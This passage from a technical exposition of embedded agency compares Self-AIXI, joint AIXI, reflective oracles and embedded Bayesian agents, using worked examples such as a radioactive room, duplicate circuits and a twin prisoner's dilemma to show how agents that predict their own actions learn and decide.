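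All this requires a record of the actions the robot performed. Suppose instead that the log stores the action the robot selected, and that radiation garbles the signal on its way to the motors. The log then contains only correct actions, and the self-model gives the next correct action a probability close to 1. The failures appear only in the percepts, since a correct command in that room succeeds half the time. The robot's environment model can learn that pattern, but so can AIXI's. The self-model helps only when the fault occurs before the log entry, so that the history contains actions the robot did not select.

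### Doubt about actions never taken

The same calculation can lead the robot to choose the worse route. Suppose the room is clean and the robot would always act correctly there, but its self-model starts by assigning correct action a probability of 0.5 because it has no evidence either way. The robot still takes route B. It never enters the room, so it never records the actions that would correct its self-model, and it keeps earning 0.7 when it could earn 1.

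Wyeth presents a more striking case, which he credits to a researcher called Diffractor. An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, and AIXI would do that because it assumes it will follow its own plan. Self-AIXI may suspect that it would choose to sink once in the water. If it suspects this, it never jumps, so it never learns that it would have swum. An agent that planned ahead would trust itself to swim, but it could not then learn that radiation sometimes corrupts its actions. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable.

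The strength of this self-doubt depends on whether the agent, when it values an action, first updates its self-model as if it had already performed that action or leaves the model's weights as they are. Catt and colleagues leave this unclear. Suppose a robot has gone through the left of two doors every day, and its self-model has narrowed to two policies. One, with weight 0.99, always goes left but would pull the correct lever behind either door. The other, with weight 0.01, chooses every action by flipping a coin. The correct lever gives a reward of 0.8 behind the left door and 1 behind the right.

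If the robot doesn't update the weights, it expects to pull the correct lever behind the right door with probability 0.995. The right door is worth 0.995 and the left door 0.796, so it goes right. If it updates them first, it rules out the policy that always goes left, because that policy gave going right a probability of zero. Only the coin-flipping policy remains, so the right door is worth 0.5 and the robot goes left again.

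The value formula above updates the self-model's weights on the action under consideration before evaluating that action, because it conditions the self-model on a history that includes it. Another formula in the paper uses the old weights. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that this second formula is inconsistent with the rest of the paper and probably unintended. Using the old weights would make Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for one step, meaning that it would consider only what an action causes. Updating first makes it an evidential decision theorist, which also considers what the action reveals.

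The island case also shows a gap in the proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the two agents' values shrinks to zero, but only if the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that policy is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour must not be much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this condition holds, and Wyeth objects that it nearly assumes the conclusion. They also do not give a policy class that contains the agent, and adding its policy to a class changes the self-model, which may change the policy again. In 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* supplied a suitable class, built from programs that can consult a reflective oracle, but did not address the off-policy condition. Wyeth proposed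 a different theorem based on self-trust, but has since marked its proof as broken. In 2026, Kim and Lee removed the off-policy condition by changing the agent so that it acts at random in a small fixed share of cycles and so keeps trying actions it would otherwise avoid. Their proof still requires the policy class to contain the agent, and it guarantees only that the agent ends up close to optimal, within a margin that depends on how often it explores.

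Random exploration would eventually get the islander into the water, though an agent that sometimes jumps at random may also sometimes sink at random.

The original theorem does not cover the radioactive room because it assumes that the agent selected every recorded action. A robot that satisfies this assumption always acts correctly in the room, and once its self-model has learned this, it takes route A, as AIXI does. When radiation overrides some of the robot's selections, the recorded actions follow a different policy from the one in the theorem. The self-model can still learn that policy if the class contains it, because the update formula does not depend on what produced an action.

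### The present action is still a free choice

Self-AIXI uses its self-model to predict all its later actions. The self-model also assigns probabilities to the current action, but the agent does not use them when it values its options. If the self-model assigns 99.9% probability to the robot pulling the left lever, the robot still values each lever as though it were free to pull either one.

This can matter even when the self-model is accurate. Suppose the robot is already in the radioactive room and can press a green button, which gives a reward of 1, press a red button, which gives −10, or wait, which gives 0.3. Whenever it selects green, radiation makes it press red half the time, and the log records the button it pressed. In the history, pressing green is therefore always followed by a reward of 1 and pressing red by −10. Self-AIXI values green at 1, waiting at 0.3 and red at −10, so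 it selects green. Its average reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, much worse than the 0.3 it would get by waiting.

One step earlier, outside the door, the robot would have used the same self-model to predict that half of its presses in that room land on the red button, and it would have stayed out. Self-AIXI can guard against mistakes it expects to make later, but not against one it is about to make. It therefore still makes the second assumption in the Cartesian boundary, that the agent's action is a free input to its world model, but only for one action at a time.

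The five-and-ten problem recurs here. If every policy in the self-model gives an action a probability of zero, updating on that action means dividing by zero. Including a policy that acts at random prevents this by giving every action a positive probability. But the agent may then misjudge unusual actions, as in the two-door example. There, the value of going through the right door comes entirely from the coin-flipping policy, and the robot avoids that door because only an erratic version of itself would go through it. Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example involves the same mistake.

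### Two circuits with the same record

Two pieces of hardware that behave identically today may behave differently later. Suppose a robot runs on one of two circuits that produce the same actions for the first 1,000 steps. If the circuit is flawed, a part fails at step 1,001 and the robot always pulls the wrong lever from then on, whereas the sound circuit keeps working as before.

Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that the sound circuit produces and $\pi_2$ the policy that the flawed one produces. After 1,000 actions, the ratio of their weights is

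$$\frac{\omega(\pi_1\mid h_{1:1000})}{\omega(\pi_2\mid h_{1:1000})}=\frac{\omega(\pi_1)}{\omega(\pi_2)}\,\prod_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid h_{<i})}{\pi_2(a_i\mid h_{<i})}=\frac{\omega(\pi_1)}{\omega(\pi_2)}$$

The two policies gave each recorded action the same probability, so every factor in the product equals 1 and the record leaves the odds unchanged. If the odds started at 9 to 1 in favour of the sound circuit, they are still 9 to 1 just before the failure, whichever circuit is in the robot.

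A prior that favours simple policies would not help the robot find the flaw. Describing $\pi_2$ means specifying when the change happens, and writing 1,001 in binary takes ten bits. If each bit halves the weight, $\pi_2$ starts with roughly a thousandth of the weight of $\pi_1$. The robot is then confident that nothing will go wrong at step 1,001, and equally confident whether its circuit is flawed or sound.

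The first wrong pull rules out $\pi_1$, which gave it a probability of zero, so the self-model adjusts at once if the robot survives the part's failure. If the failure stops the robot altogether, the robot records no wrong pull from which its self-model could learn.

The radioactive room was easier because the fault had already affected the robot's actions and a warning sign had appeared on the meter. A self-model can learn about any hardware feature that has left a pattern in the recorded behaviour, but it has no evidence about a flaw that has made no difference yet, even one that would be obvious to an engineer who opened the case.

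The robot might get that evidence by watching other robots. Suppose its camera shows 500 robots of the same model, and all of them start pulling the wrong lever at step 1,001. Self-AIXI's environment model learns the pattern and predicts that the next robot it watches will fail too. But these observations don't change the weights in its self-model, which only its own actions can change. The policy class may contain a policy that does whatever those other robots did, and this policy would predict the failure. But its weight depends on its prior and on the first 1,000 actions, which it predicted no better than $\pi_1$ did.

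### Whether separate beliefs matter

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent because its mixture over policies is separate from its mixture over environments. Meulemans and colleagues accept that it has a self-model, but in their view this separation means it does not model itself as part of the environment. They reserve "embedded" for agents whose beliefs about themselves and about the environment are coupled, meaning that evidence about one can change the other.

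Wyeth thinks the separation matters less than it seems to. Any distribution over whole histories can be split into a policy, which predicts each action from what came before it, and an environment, which does the same for each percept. Self-AIXI's mixtures can contain both if their classes are rich enough. Wyeth shows that when reflective oracles define both classes, the probabilities that Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures and a single mixture over whole histories give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Both approaches can therefore learn the same patterns from enough data, and he concludes that the choice between them is essentially one of inductive bias, meaning which patterns the agent expects at the start.

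These positions are compatible because Meulemans and colleagues describe how Self-AIXI organises its beliefs, while Wyeth's result concerns what it can eventually predict. A constant factor can be so large that an agent with 1,000 steps before a part fails may not have time to overcome it. Wyeth's result also depends on the reflective-oracle classes. With AIXI's original class of lower semicomputable hypotheses, a single mixture over actions and percepts behaves differently.

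## Joint AIXI: one predictor for actions and percepts

AIXI takes its actions as inputs. In 2003 Hutter mentioned an alternative that he had not managed to rule out. In it, the agent treats its actions as random variables, predicts them with the universal distribution along with everything else, and then conditions on them. More than twenty years later, in their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI and regard as the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. Earlier researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

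### One mixture over whole histories

Joint AIXI's hypotheses are universes. A universe $\rho$ is a single probability distribution over whole histories, so it predicts each action from what came before, and each percept in the same way. The agent mixes all lower semicomputable universes:

$$\xi_U(h_{1:t})=\sum_{\rho}w(\rho)\,\rho(h_{1:t})$$

AIXI's programs read the actions and print the percepts. Joint AIXI's programs read nothing and print the whole record.

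To plan, joint AIXI needs the probability of each percept after each action it might take. It gets this from the mixture by conditioning:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\rho}w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\rho)\,\frac{\rho(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

It then puts these forecasts into AIXI's planning formula in place of AIXI's own.

Self-AIXI's beliefs amount to a mixture over pairs of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, with each pair weighted by $\omega(\pi)\,w(\nu)$. Because this weight is a product, the mixture splits into a forecast of actions and a forecast of percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that the forecast of percepts is AIXI's, up to a constant factor. The self-model therefore never changes what the agent expects to see after a given action.

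Joint AIXI doesn't assume this independence. One short program can run both the agent's robot and the 500 robots of the same model on its camera, and that program has a single weight. If all 500 start pulling the wrong lever at step 1,001, the joint predictor can raise its probability that the agent's robot will too. Self-AIXI's separate self-model could not use that evidence.

### A planner that ignores the self-model

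The joint predictor includes a self-model, $\xi_U(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, but joint AIXI's planner doesn't use it. The planning formula takes a maximum at every future step, as AIXI's does.

Suppose the joint predictor has learned from reversible tests that a robot with a magnet on its comparison chip always pulls the wrong lever. It then forecasts later pulls correctly, but the planner still calculates future reward from the best pull instead of the pull the robot will make. Joint AIXI therefore accepts the magnet for a small immediate reward, as AIXI did.

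Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that, like Self-AIXI, maximises only over the present action, and say the same methods would apply to it. If this variant predicted its later pulls with $\xi_U$, it would refuse the magnet. So an agent can learn an accurate self-model and still plan without using it.

### The agent's own action as evidence

The percept forecast uses weights already updated on the action under consideration. A universe that assigned high probability to this action gains weight before any percept arrives, so the agent's own choice counts as evidence about which universe it is in.

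Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In the first, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and a reward arrives with probability 0.9. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. In neither universe does the action affect the reward. If the agent conditions on taking action 1, the first universe rises to a weight of 0.9, and the probability of a reward is

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

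If it conditions on action 0, the weights swap and the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. AIXI would leave the weights equal and predict a reward with probability 0.5 for either action.

Joint AIXI's rule is a form of sequential action-evidential decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the evidential choice as the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. The rule is sequential because the agent applies it in every cycle, and action-evidential because it conditions on the next action rather than on a whole policy. Causal decision theory instead treats the choice as an intervention from outside.

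The two rules disagree once action 1 carries a reward penalty. If the penalty is 0.3, the evidential agent compares 0.82 − 0.3 = 0.52 with 0.18 and takes action 1, while the causal agent compares 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 with 0.5 and takes action 0. In both universes the agent would get 0.3 more reward from action 0, so the causal agent seems right here. Evidential reasoning looks better when an agent faces a copy of itself, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because its choice indicates what the copy will choose.

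Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI's rule somewhat short-sighted because it plans ahead without conditioning on the later actions it intends to take. If the agent in the example intends to take action 1 twice and conditions on both actions, the weight of the first universe rises to about 0.99 and the probability of the first reward rises to 0.89, compared with the 0.82 that joint AIXI uses.

They also describe a mixture that combines the two approaches. It extracts each universe's rule for percepts, averages those rules, and updates the weights only on percepts. With the two universes above, it predicts 0.5 for either action, as a causal agent would. But the 50–50 blend of the two is itself a universe, whose rule for percepts gives 0.82 for one action and 0.18 for the other. The new mixture includes this blend as another hypothesis, which is weighted by how well it predicts the rewards that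 arrive. Wyeth and Hutter describe the mixture as giving some weight to both theories but evaluating them by causal standards.

### When actions outweigh percepts

Counting actions as evidence can do harm even when the actions themselves don't reduce reward. Suppose the agent's only hypotheses are the two universes above, and rewards actually arrive in one cycle out of ten. The agent always takes action 1, because that always makes a reward look more likely. After 100 cycles with 10 rewards, the percepts favour the second universe by $9^{80}$ to 1. But each action favours the first universe by 9 to 1, so 100 actions favour it by $9^{100}$ to 1. The combined odds are $9^{20}$ to 1 for the first universe, so the agent still expects a reward with probability 0.9.

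Neither universe describes an agent that always takes action 1. Joint AIXI's class contains a universe that does, with rewards in a tenth of cycles, and that universe would soon have more weight than the other two. This correction works whenever the class contains the process that produces the whole history. That isn't guaranteed for Joint AIXI, because its actions come from a maximisation that is harder to compute than any universe in its class.

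### An environment that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions joint AIXI would take, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward, with no other observation.

The joint predictor can fail to learn this. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies binary sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. The motivation was classification, where labels may follow a simple rule even if the images do not. Hutter had asked in 2004 whether the universal predictor learns such a rule, and experts failed to settle the question for six years. The paper proves that it can fail, by constructing a sequence on which the predictor's probability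 for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

The construction relies on the predictor's probabilities being computable only from below, as estimates that keep rising. It starts with a number $n$ and an empty string. It waits until the estimate for one of the two possible one-bit extensions exceeds $2^{-n}$, then adds the other bit, and repeats. Each step excludes at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the string must eventually stop growing, and at that point neither extension has a probability above $2^{-n}$. The string itself is much more probable, because a short program can print it using only $n$. For $n=100$, the string has a probability of very roughly $2^{-14}$, and its two extensions together have at most $2^{-99}$. Nearly all of the string's probability therefore comes from programs that print it and then nothing more.

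Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and write every bit twice. At infinitely many of the repeated bits, a fixed share of the probability is missing. The predictor doesn't come to favour the wrong bit, and the right bit's probability always stays above some fixed level. If joint AIXI treated missing probability as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues proposed for AIXI, it would keep estimating a substantial risk of death in an environment that only returns its own signals.

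One predictor dominates another if its probability for every history is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. On the adversary's sequence, the probability that AIXI's mixture gives the correct rewards never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment. The joint predictor's probability for those rewards goes to zero, because it is a product with infinitely many factors that fall short of 1 by a fixed margin. Its percept forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's forecasts do not dominate the joint predictor's either.

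This holds even though the joint mixture dominates the product mixture on complete histories, because a complete history includes the actions. A predictor that forecasts the actions much better can forecast the percepts much worse and still assign the whole history a high probability, as happened with the 100 cycles above.

### What normalisation repairs

The failure arises because the predictor's probabilities sum to less than one, so Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales them to sum to one, may help. If the predictor assigns probability 0.30 to the right reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalisation changes these to about 0.97 and 0.03.

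Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns any computable rule of this kind, even if the rule applies to only some of the bits and the rest are arbitrary. Because the rule is computable, any program that eventually breaks it can be converted into one that stops at the first violation, and so marks its own end. A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, shows that the share of the total weight held by programs that mark their own end goes to zero along any infinite sequence. The normalised probability of a violation therefore goes to zero too. The result surprised them because it depends on normalisation, while other theorems about this predictor do not.

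From this, Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the normalised joint predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts keep coming. For example, the guarantee covers a lever that always gives a reward. They doubt that it extends to random environments, such as a lever that gives a reward 70% of the time, but the question is open. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly the predictor learns, whereas AIXI's percept forecasts converge fast in random environments too.

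The largest open question is whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence of actions itself. Such a sequence has to be uncomputable. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send 1 forever. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, the whole history would be computable, and by Solomonoff's original theorem the predictor would learn it. The negative results show that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, but they do not show that it behaves badly. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

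### Reflective oracles

The underlying problem is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not in its own hypothesis class. Because joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, it lacks a grain of truth about those actions, which make up half of the record.

Simply adding computing power to the hypotheses doesn't help. If every program can use a device that solves the halting problem, the programs can compute the old predictor's forecasts, but not those of the best predictor for the enlarged class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the same problem arises with any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

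Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, close the gap by sometimes answering at random. Each query to the oracle consists of a program, a history and a threshold $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability that the program will print 1 next is above $p$, and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer either way at random.

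*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses an example to show why the oracle's answers must sometimes be random. A program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. By querying successive thresholds, a program can estimate any probability, including its own, to any desired precision.

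If a program may run forever without printing anything, the oracle's answers also divide the lost probability among the possible outputs, so every hypothesis predicts with probabilities that sum to one.

### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective universal inductor is a universal mixture over all programs that can query one reflective oracle. It belongs to the class it mixes and dominates every other member. Kusum uses these two facts to extend the results on partly arbitrary sequences.

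For example, in the copying environment, one hypothesis uses the inductor's own forecast for each action and then predicts with certainty that the reward will match the action. A program can do this by consulting the oracle, so the hypothesis is in the class, and the inductor can fall behind it by only a bounded amount. The two make the same forecasts for actions, so the whole difference comes from the rewards, and the inductor's probability for the correct reward must approach 1. This argument fails for the ordinary joint predictor, because programs without the oracle cannot, in general, compute its forecasts.

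Kusum proves that the same method works for random rules. The inductor's forecasts for the bits that the rule covers converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1, whatever process generates the other bits. If the rule's description and a fixed overhead together take 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over an endless sequence. The proof does not answer the question Lattimore and his co-authors left open about the ordinary predictor.

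Kusum's theorems are about bit sequences, but they also apply to agents if some of the bits encode actions and the rest encode percepts. The inductor then learns to predict the percepts of any computable environment, random or not, even if the actions come from a process outside the inductor's class. It learns this only along the history that occurs. For an action the agent never takes, the forecast can still reflect what taking that action would reveal about the universe, as with the 0.82 and 0.18 in the example.

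### Reflective AIXI

To learn to predict its own actions as well as its percepts, an agent has to belong to its own model class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor defined such an agent, reflective AIXI, in 2015. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. It uses an oracle to find which of two actions has the higher value. When the values are equal, the oracle can answer at random because both actions are equally good.

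*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy and a best policy for each reasonable prior over the class. An agent that follows one of these best policies in a computable environment can therefore give positive weight to the history it produces, so its actions no longer need to be treated as if an adversary chose them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for the same purpose, and its hypotheses describe universes that include the agent.

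Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. One reason is that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a randomised procedure can approximate the agent. The procedure can be stopped at any time to give an answer, and its approximation improves the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that exact AIXI can be approximated this way.

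The serious limitation they name is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent upgrades itself and then uses its new abilities to make further upgrades. A real robot might buy a processor twice as fast so that it could plan further ahead. Reflective AIXI's definition already gives it the best action in every cycle, so a faster processor would not improve its thinking.

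Reflective oracles remove the last of the five assumptions in the Cartesian boundary, that the agent is computationally stronger than anything in its hypotheses. The agent and its hypotheses are now equally strong, although both are far stronger than any real computer. Joint prediction had already removed the first assumption, that the agent does not predict its own behaviour, and the oracle allows these predictions to be correct.

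The decision rule, not the oracle, determines whether the second assumption still holds. An agent that reads its action as evidence no longer treats the rest of the world as fixed when it compares options, but it still has to evaluate actions it is almost certain not to take. The third and fourth assumptions remain. The sets of actions and percepts are fixed in advance, and nothing in the environment can affect the calculations or the oracle's answers.

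## Embedded Bayesian agents: beliefs about a universe that includes the agent

Wyeth and Hutter could prove little about how joint AIXI would act, because its own actions come from outside its hypothesis class. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a team at Google and Google DeepMind that includes Hutter starts from the same kind of mixture over universes but restores the grain of truth. They make a stronger claim for self-prediction than any of the work described so far, writing that predicting actions and percepts together "lifts the barrier between external environment and self". They call this their key step towards embeddedness.

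Meulemans and colleagues' interest in embeddedness comes from settings with several learning agents. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules while the agent learns. That assumption fails when the environment contains another learner, such as a rival in a negotiation. To predict the rival well, the agent has to consider what the rival predicts about it, and the rival has to consider the agent's predictions too. If the agent's world model leaves out the agent itself, the rival in that model has no agent to make predictions about. They therefore include the agent in its own world model, and call an agent with such a model an embedded Bayesian agent.

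### Two updates in every cycle

Like joint AIXI, an embedded Bayesian agent forecasts with a mixture over universes. Its class can be as small as two universes or as large as all the computable ones. The mixture, written $M$, gives each universe $\rho$ a weight $w(\rho)$, which the agent changes twice in every cycle, first when it acts and then when the percept arrives:

$$w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\rho\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{M(a_t\mid h_{<t})},\qquad w(\rho\mid h_{1:t})=w(\rho\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

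Self-AIXI makes the same two updates, but to two separate sets of weights. An embedded Bayesian agent makes both updates to the same weights, so it can learn about the environment from its own actions and about its own policy from its percepts.

If the class contains the true universe, the agent's forecasts of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds even if the environment is unstable or contains other agents that are still learning. Meulemans and colleagues show that, with a reflective oracle, the class can include every computable universe as well as the universes in which such agents act.

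The "true universe" includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's planning method and prior. A designer who changes an embedded Bayesian agent's prior may therefore also change the universe it is trying to learn about. This doesn't happen with AIXI, because its true environment does not depend on its prior.

### What a broken fan reveals about a policy

A simple example shows the effect of sharing the weights. Suppose a robot's cooling fan is either broken or working, and its policy is either failing or sound, which makes four hypotheses. Both policies would have produced the same actions so far, but from tomorrow the failing policy will pull the wrong lever 90% of the time and the sound policy 10% of the time. The robot gives each fault a probability of 0.5. It then receives the percept "fan stopped", which has a probability of 0.9 if the fan is broken and 0.1 if it is working.

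If the robot's beliefs about its policy and its fan are independent, as Self-AIXI's would be, each of the four combinations starts with a weight of 0.25. The percept raises the probability of a broken fan to 0.9 and leaves the probability of a failing policy at 0.5.

Now suppose the robot expects the two faults to occur together, perhaps because hot processors make mistakes. It gives a weight of 0.45 to each matched combination and 0.05 to each mismatch.

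| Fan | Policy | Weight before | Probability of "fan stopped" | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Failing | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Broken | Sound | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Working | Failing | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Working | Sound | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The probability of a failing policy rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 before the robot has made a mistake. Conversely, if the robot gets no reading from the fan and pulls the wrong lever tomorrow, the probability of a broken fan rises from 0.5 to 0.82 by the same arithmetic.

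This partly solves the problem of the two circuits, which Self-AIXI could not tell apart using the record of its own actions. With coupled beliefs, the robot could use a camera pointed into the open case to predict that the flawed part will fail.

The robot still doesn't need any concept of a processor, or of the fan as something that cools one. It has only a correlation between one kind of percept and one kind of action, which in this example came from the prior. A robot that started with independent beliefs could make the same forecast if its policy class included a policy that pulls the wrong lever after the fan stops. The two robots would then differ in which patterns they expect at the start, as Wyeth argued about Self-AIXI.

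Meulemans and colleagues note that coupling is a property of the weights, not of the forecast $M$, since $M$ can always be factored into a policy and an environment. They mention cases in which heavily coupled weights and independent weights produce exactly the same forecasts. They also prove that an agent whose prior makes its policy and environment independent behaves exactly like a decoupled agent, whether it plans ahead without limit or relies on its self-model for later steps. Putting actions and percepts into one distribution therefore does not by itself change how the agent behaves.

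### Why a simplicity prior produces coupling

Meulemans and colleagues are interested in couplings that come from what they call functional similarities between an agent and other agents. Two AI systems may start from the same base model, and two animals may share genes. Agents with different origins may also arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks. In each case the agents' behaviour has a common cause, and an agent that is unsure of the cause can learn about others from its own behaviour.

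They measure the similarity in a universe $\rho$ with policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ by comparing its weight with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

$$S(\rho)=\log_2\frac{w(\rho)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

For the robot with the fan, $S$ is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, for each matched combination and about −2.32 bits for each mismatch. Its average, weighted by the prior, is 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is zero only when the two are independent.

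A prior that favours short programs also favours universes whose parts are similar, without anyone building in that preference. For example, a warehouse might take 500 bits to describe and contain two robots, each with a control program of 1,000 bits. If the programs have nothing in common, the description of the whole universe takes about 2,500 bits. If the second robot runs a copy of the first robot's program, the description takes about 1,500 bits, plus a few to specify that the program is used twice. The second robot is part of the first robot's environment, so when the program is copied, the first robot's policy and environment share about 1,000 bits.

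*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a theorem that a Solomonoff prior over universes always couples policy and environment, whichever universal machine and encoding the designer uses to measure program length. The prior also always includes universes in which the similarity is arbitrarily large. The theorem holds with or without an oracle.

This makes coupling a consequence of Occam's razor, but the theorem establishes only that some mutual information exists. It does not guarantee that the prior couples the things a robot most needs to connect, such as its fan and its future mistakes. Meulemans and colleagues note that the measure also counts couplings unrelated to similarity, because a prior could also link a policy to environments full of agents unlike it.

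Coupled weights can speed up learning. A predictor's total error is usually measured as the number of extra bits needed to record the history using its forecasts instead of the true probabilities. If $\rho$ is the true universe, the expected error is at most $-\log_2 w(\rho)$ bits. In the warehouse with two copies, this limit is about 1,500 bits for the coupled agent and 2,500 for an agent that treats its policy and environment as independent. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by much less. If the true universe is a mismatch, the coupled agent has the higher limit. But the coupled forecasts are never worse than the independent ones when averaged over all universes, weighted by the coupled prior.

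### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an opponent that may be its exact copy. With one common set of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the agent gives a weight of $p$ to the hypothesis that its opponent is a copy, and otherwise expects the opponent to choose either move with equal probability. It also considers its own two moves equally likely under both hypotheses, so neither move changes $p$. If it treats its own move as evidence, it expects a copy to make the same move, and the two options are worth

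$$\text{cooperate: } 3p+1.5(1-p)\qquad\qquad \text{defect: } p+3(1-p)$$

Cooperation is worth more than defection when $p$ is above 3/7. An agent that doesn't count its move as evidence thinks the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whichever move it makes itself. It therefore values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3, and defects even when it is certain that it faces a copy.

An agent doesn't need much initial confidence that its opponent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider a repeated version in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to be rewarded later. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, however likely an unrelated opponent is to cooperate.

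For example, suppose each agent starts with a weight of 0.1 on "my opponent is a copy", and half the policies it considers defect in the first round, half of those defect again in the second, and so on. Both agents defect at first. Copies always make the same move, while an unrelated opponent would defect only half the time, so each round of mutual defection doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy. The weight on that hypothesis rises to 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

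The agents may also fail to cooperate. Policies that always defect have some weight, so the odds of the copy hypothesis can't keep doubling forever. If such policies hold 20% of the weight, the copy hypothesis never rises above 0.36, and the agents defect in every round. They correctly predict this defection, so like the cooperating agents, they have accurate beliefs about a universe that their own prior helped to produce.

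Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large initial weight on the copy hypothesis, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is weaker than it looks because, although the universe with copies has far more weight than any particular universe with an unrelated opponent, there are many possible unrelated opponents and their weights add up. If it takes three bits to specify that the opponent is a copy, the copy hypothesis may get only about an eighth as much weight as all the unrelated opponents together. With that weight, the agents in the example would start cooperating after a few rounds but would not cooperate in a single game.

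### The action is still free when the agent chooses

An agent that predicts its own action must still decide what to do. Meulemans and colleagues define the best response by removing the self-model from the forecast and putting an arbitrary policy $\pi$ in its place:

$$M^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;M(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

The agent then follows whichever policy has the highest value under $M^{\pi}$. Like the formula that describes AIXI, this one is a product of one part for the agent and one for the environment, and the agent's part comes from maximisation rather than prediction. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this best response ignores the self-model. If the class contains the true universe, the self-model will eventually predict the best response correctly, but the agent does not use that prediction to choose its policy.

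Joint prediction therefore removes a barrier between two sets of beliefs. The agent no longer assumes that the rest of the universe stays the same when it considers a different action, because each action changes the weights it gives to possible universes. But it still supplies the action as an input to the forecast. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as behaving as if its actions decide which universe it lives in. If every universe in its class is deterministic, considering an action rules out all the universes in which it does something else. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining universes.

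They chose this evidential rule partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation. It also fits today's foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. They offer their agents as an idealised model of AI agents built on foundation models.

#### Actions the agent is certain not to take

$M^{\pi}$ is well defined for every policy only if every action has a positive probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. An agent can satisfy it by including a universe where everything happens at random among those it considers possible, much as a coin-flipping policy kept Self-AIXI from dividing by zero.

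The condition holds at every finite time, but an agent that always cooperates may become certain of it in the limit. To define its beliefs about defecting, Meulemans and colleagues take a series of forecasts that are each slightly uncertain, and let the uncertainty shrink to zero. The answer depends on which series they take. Consider two series for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

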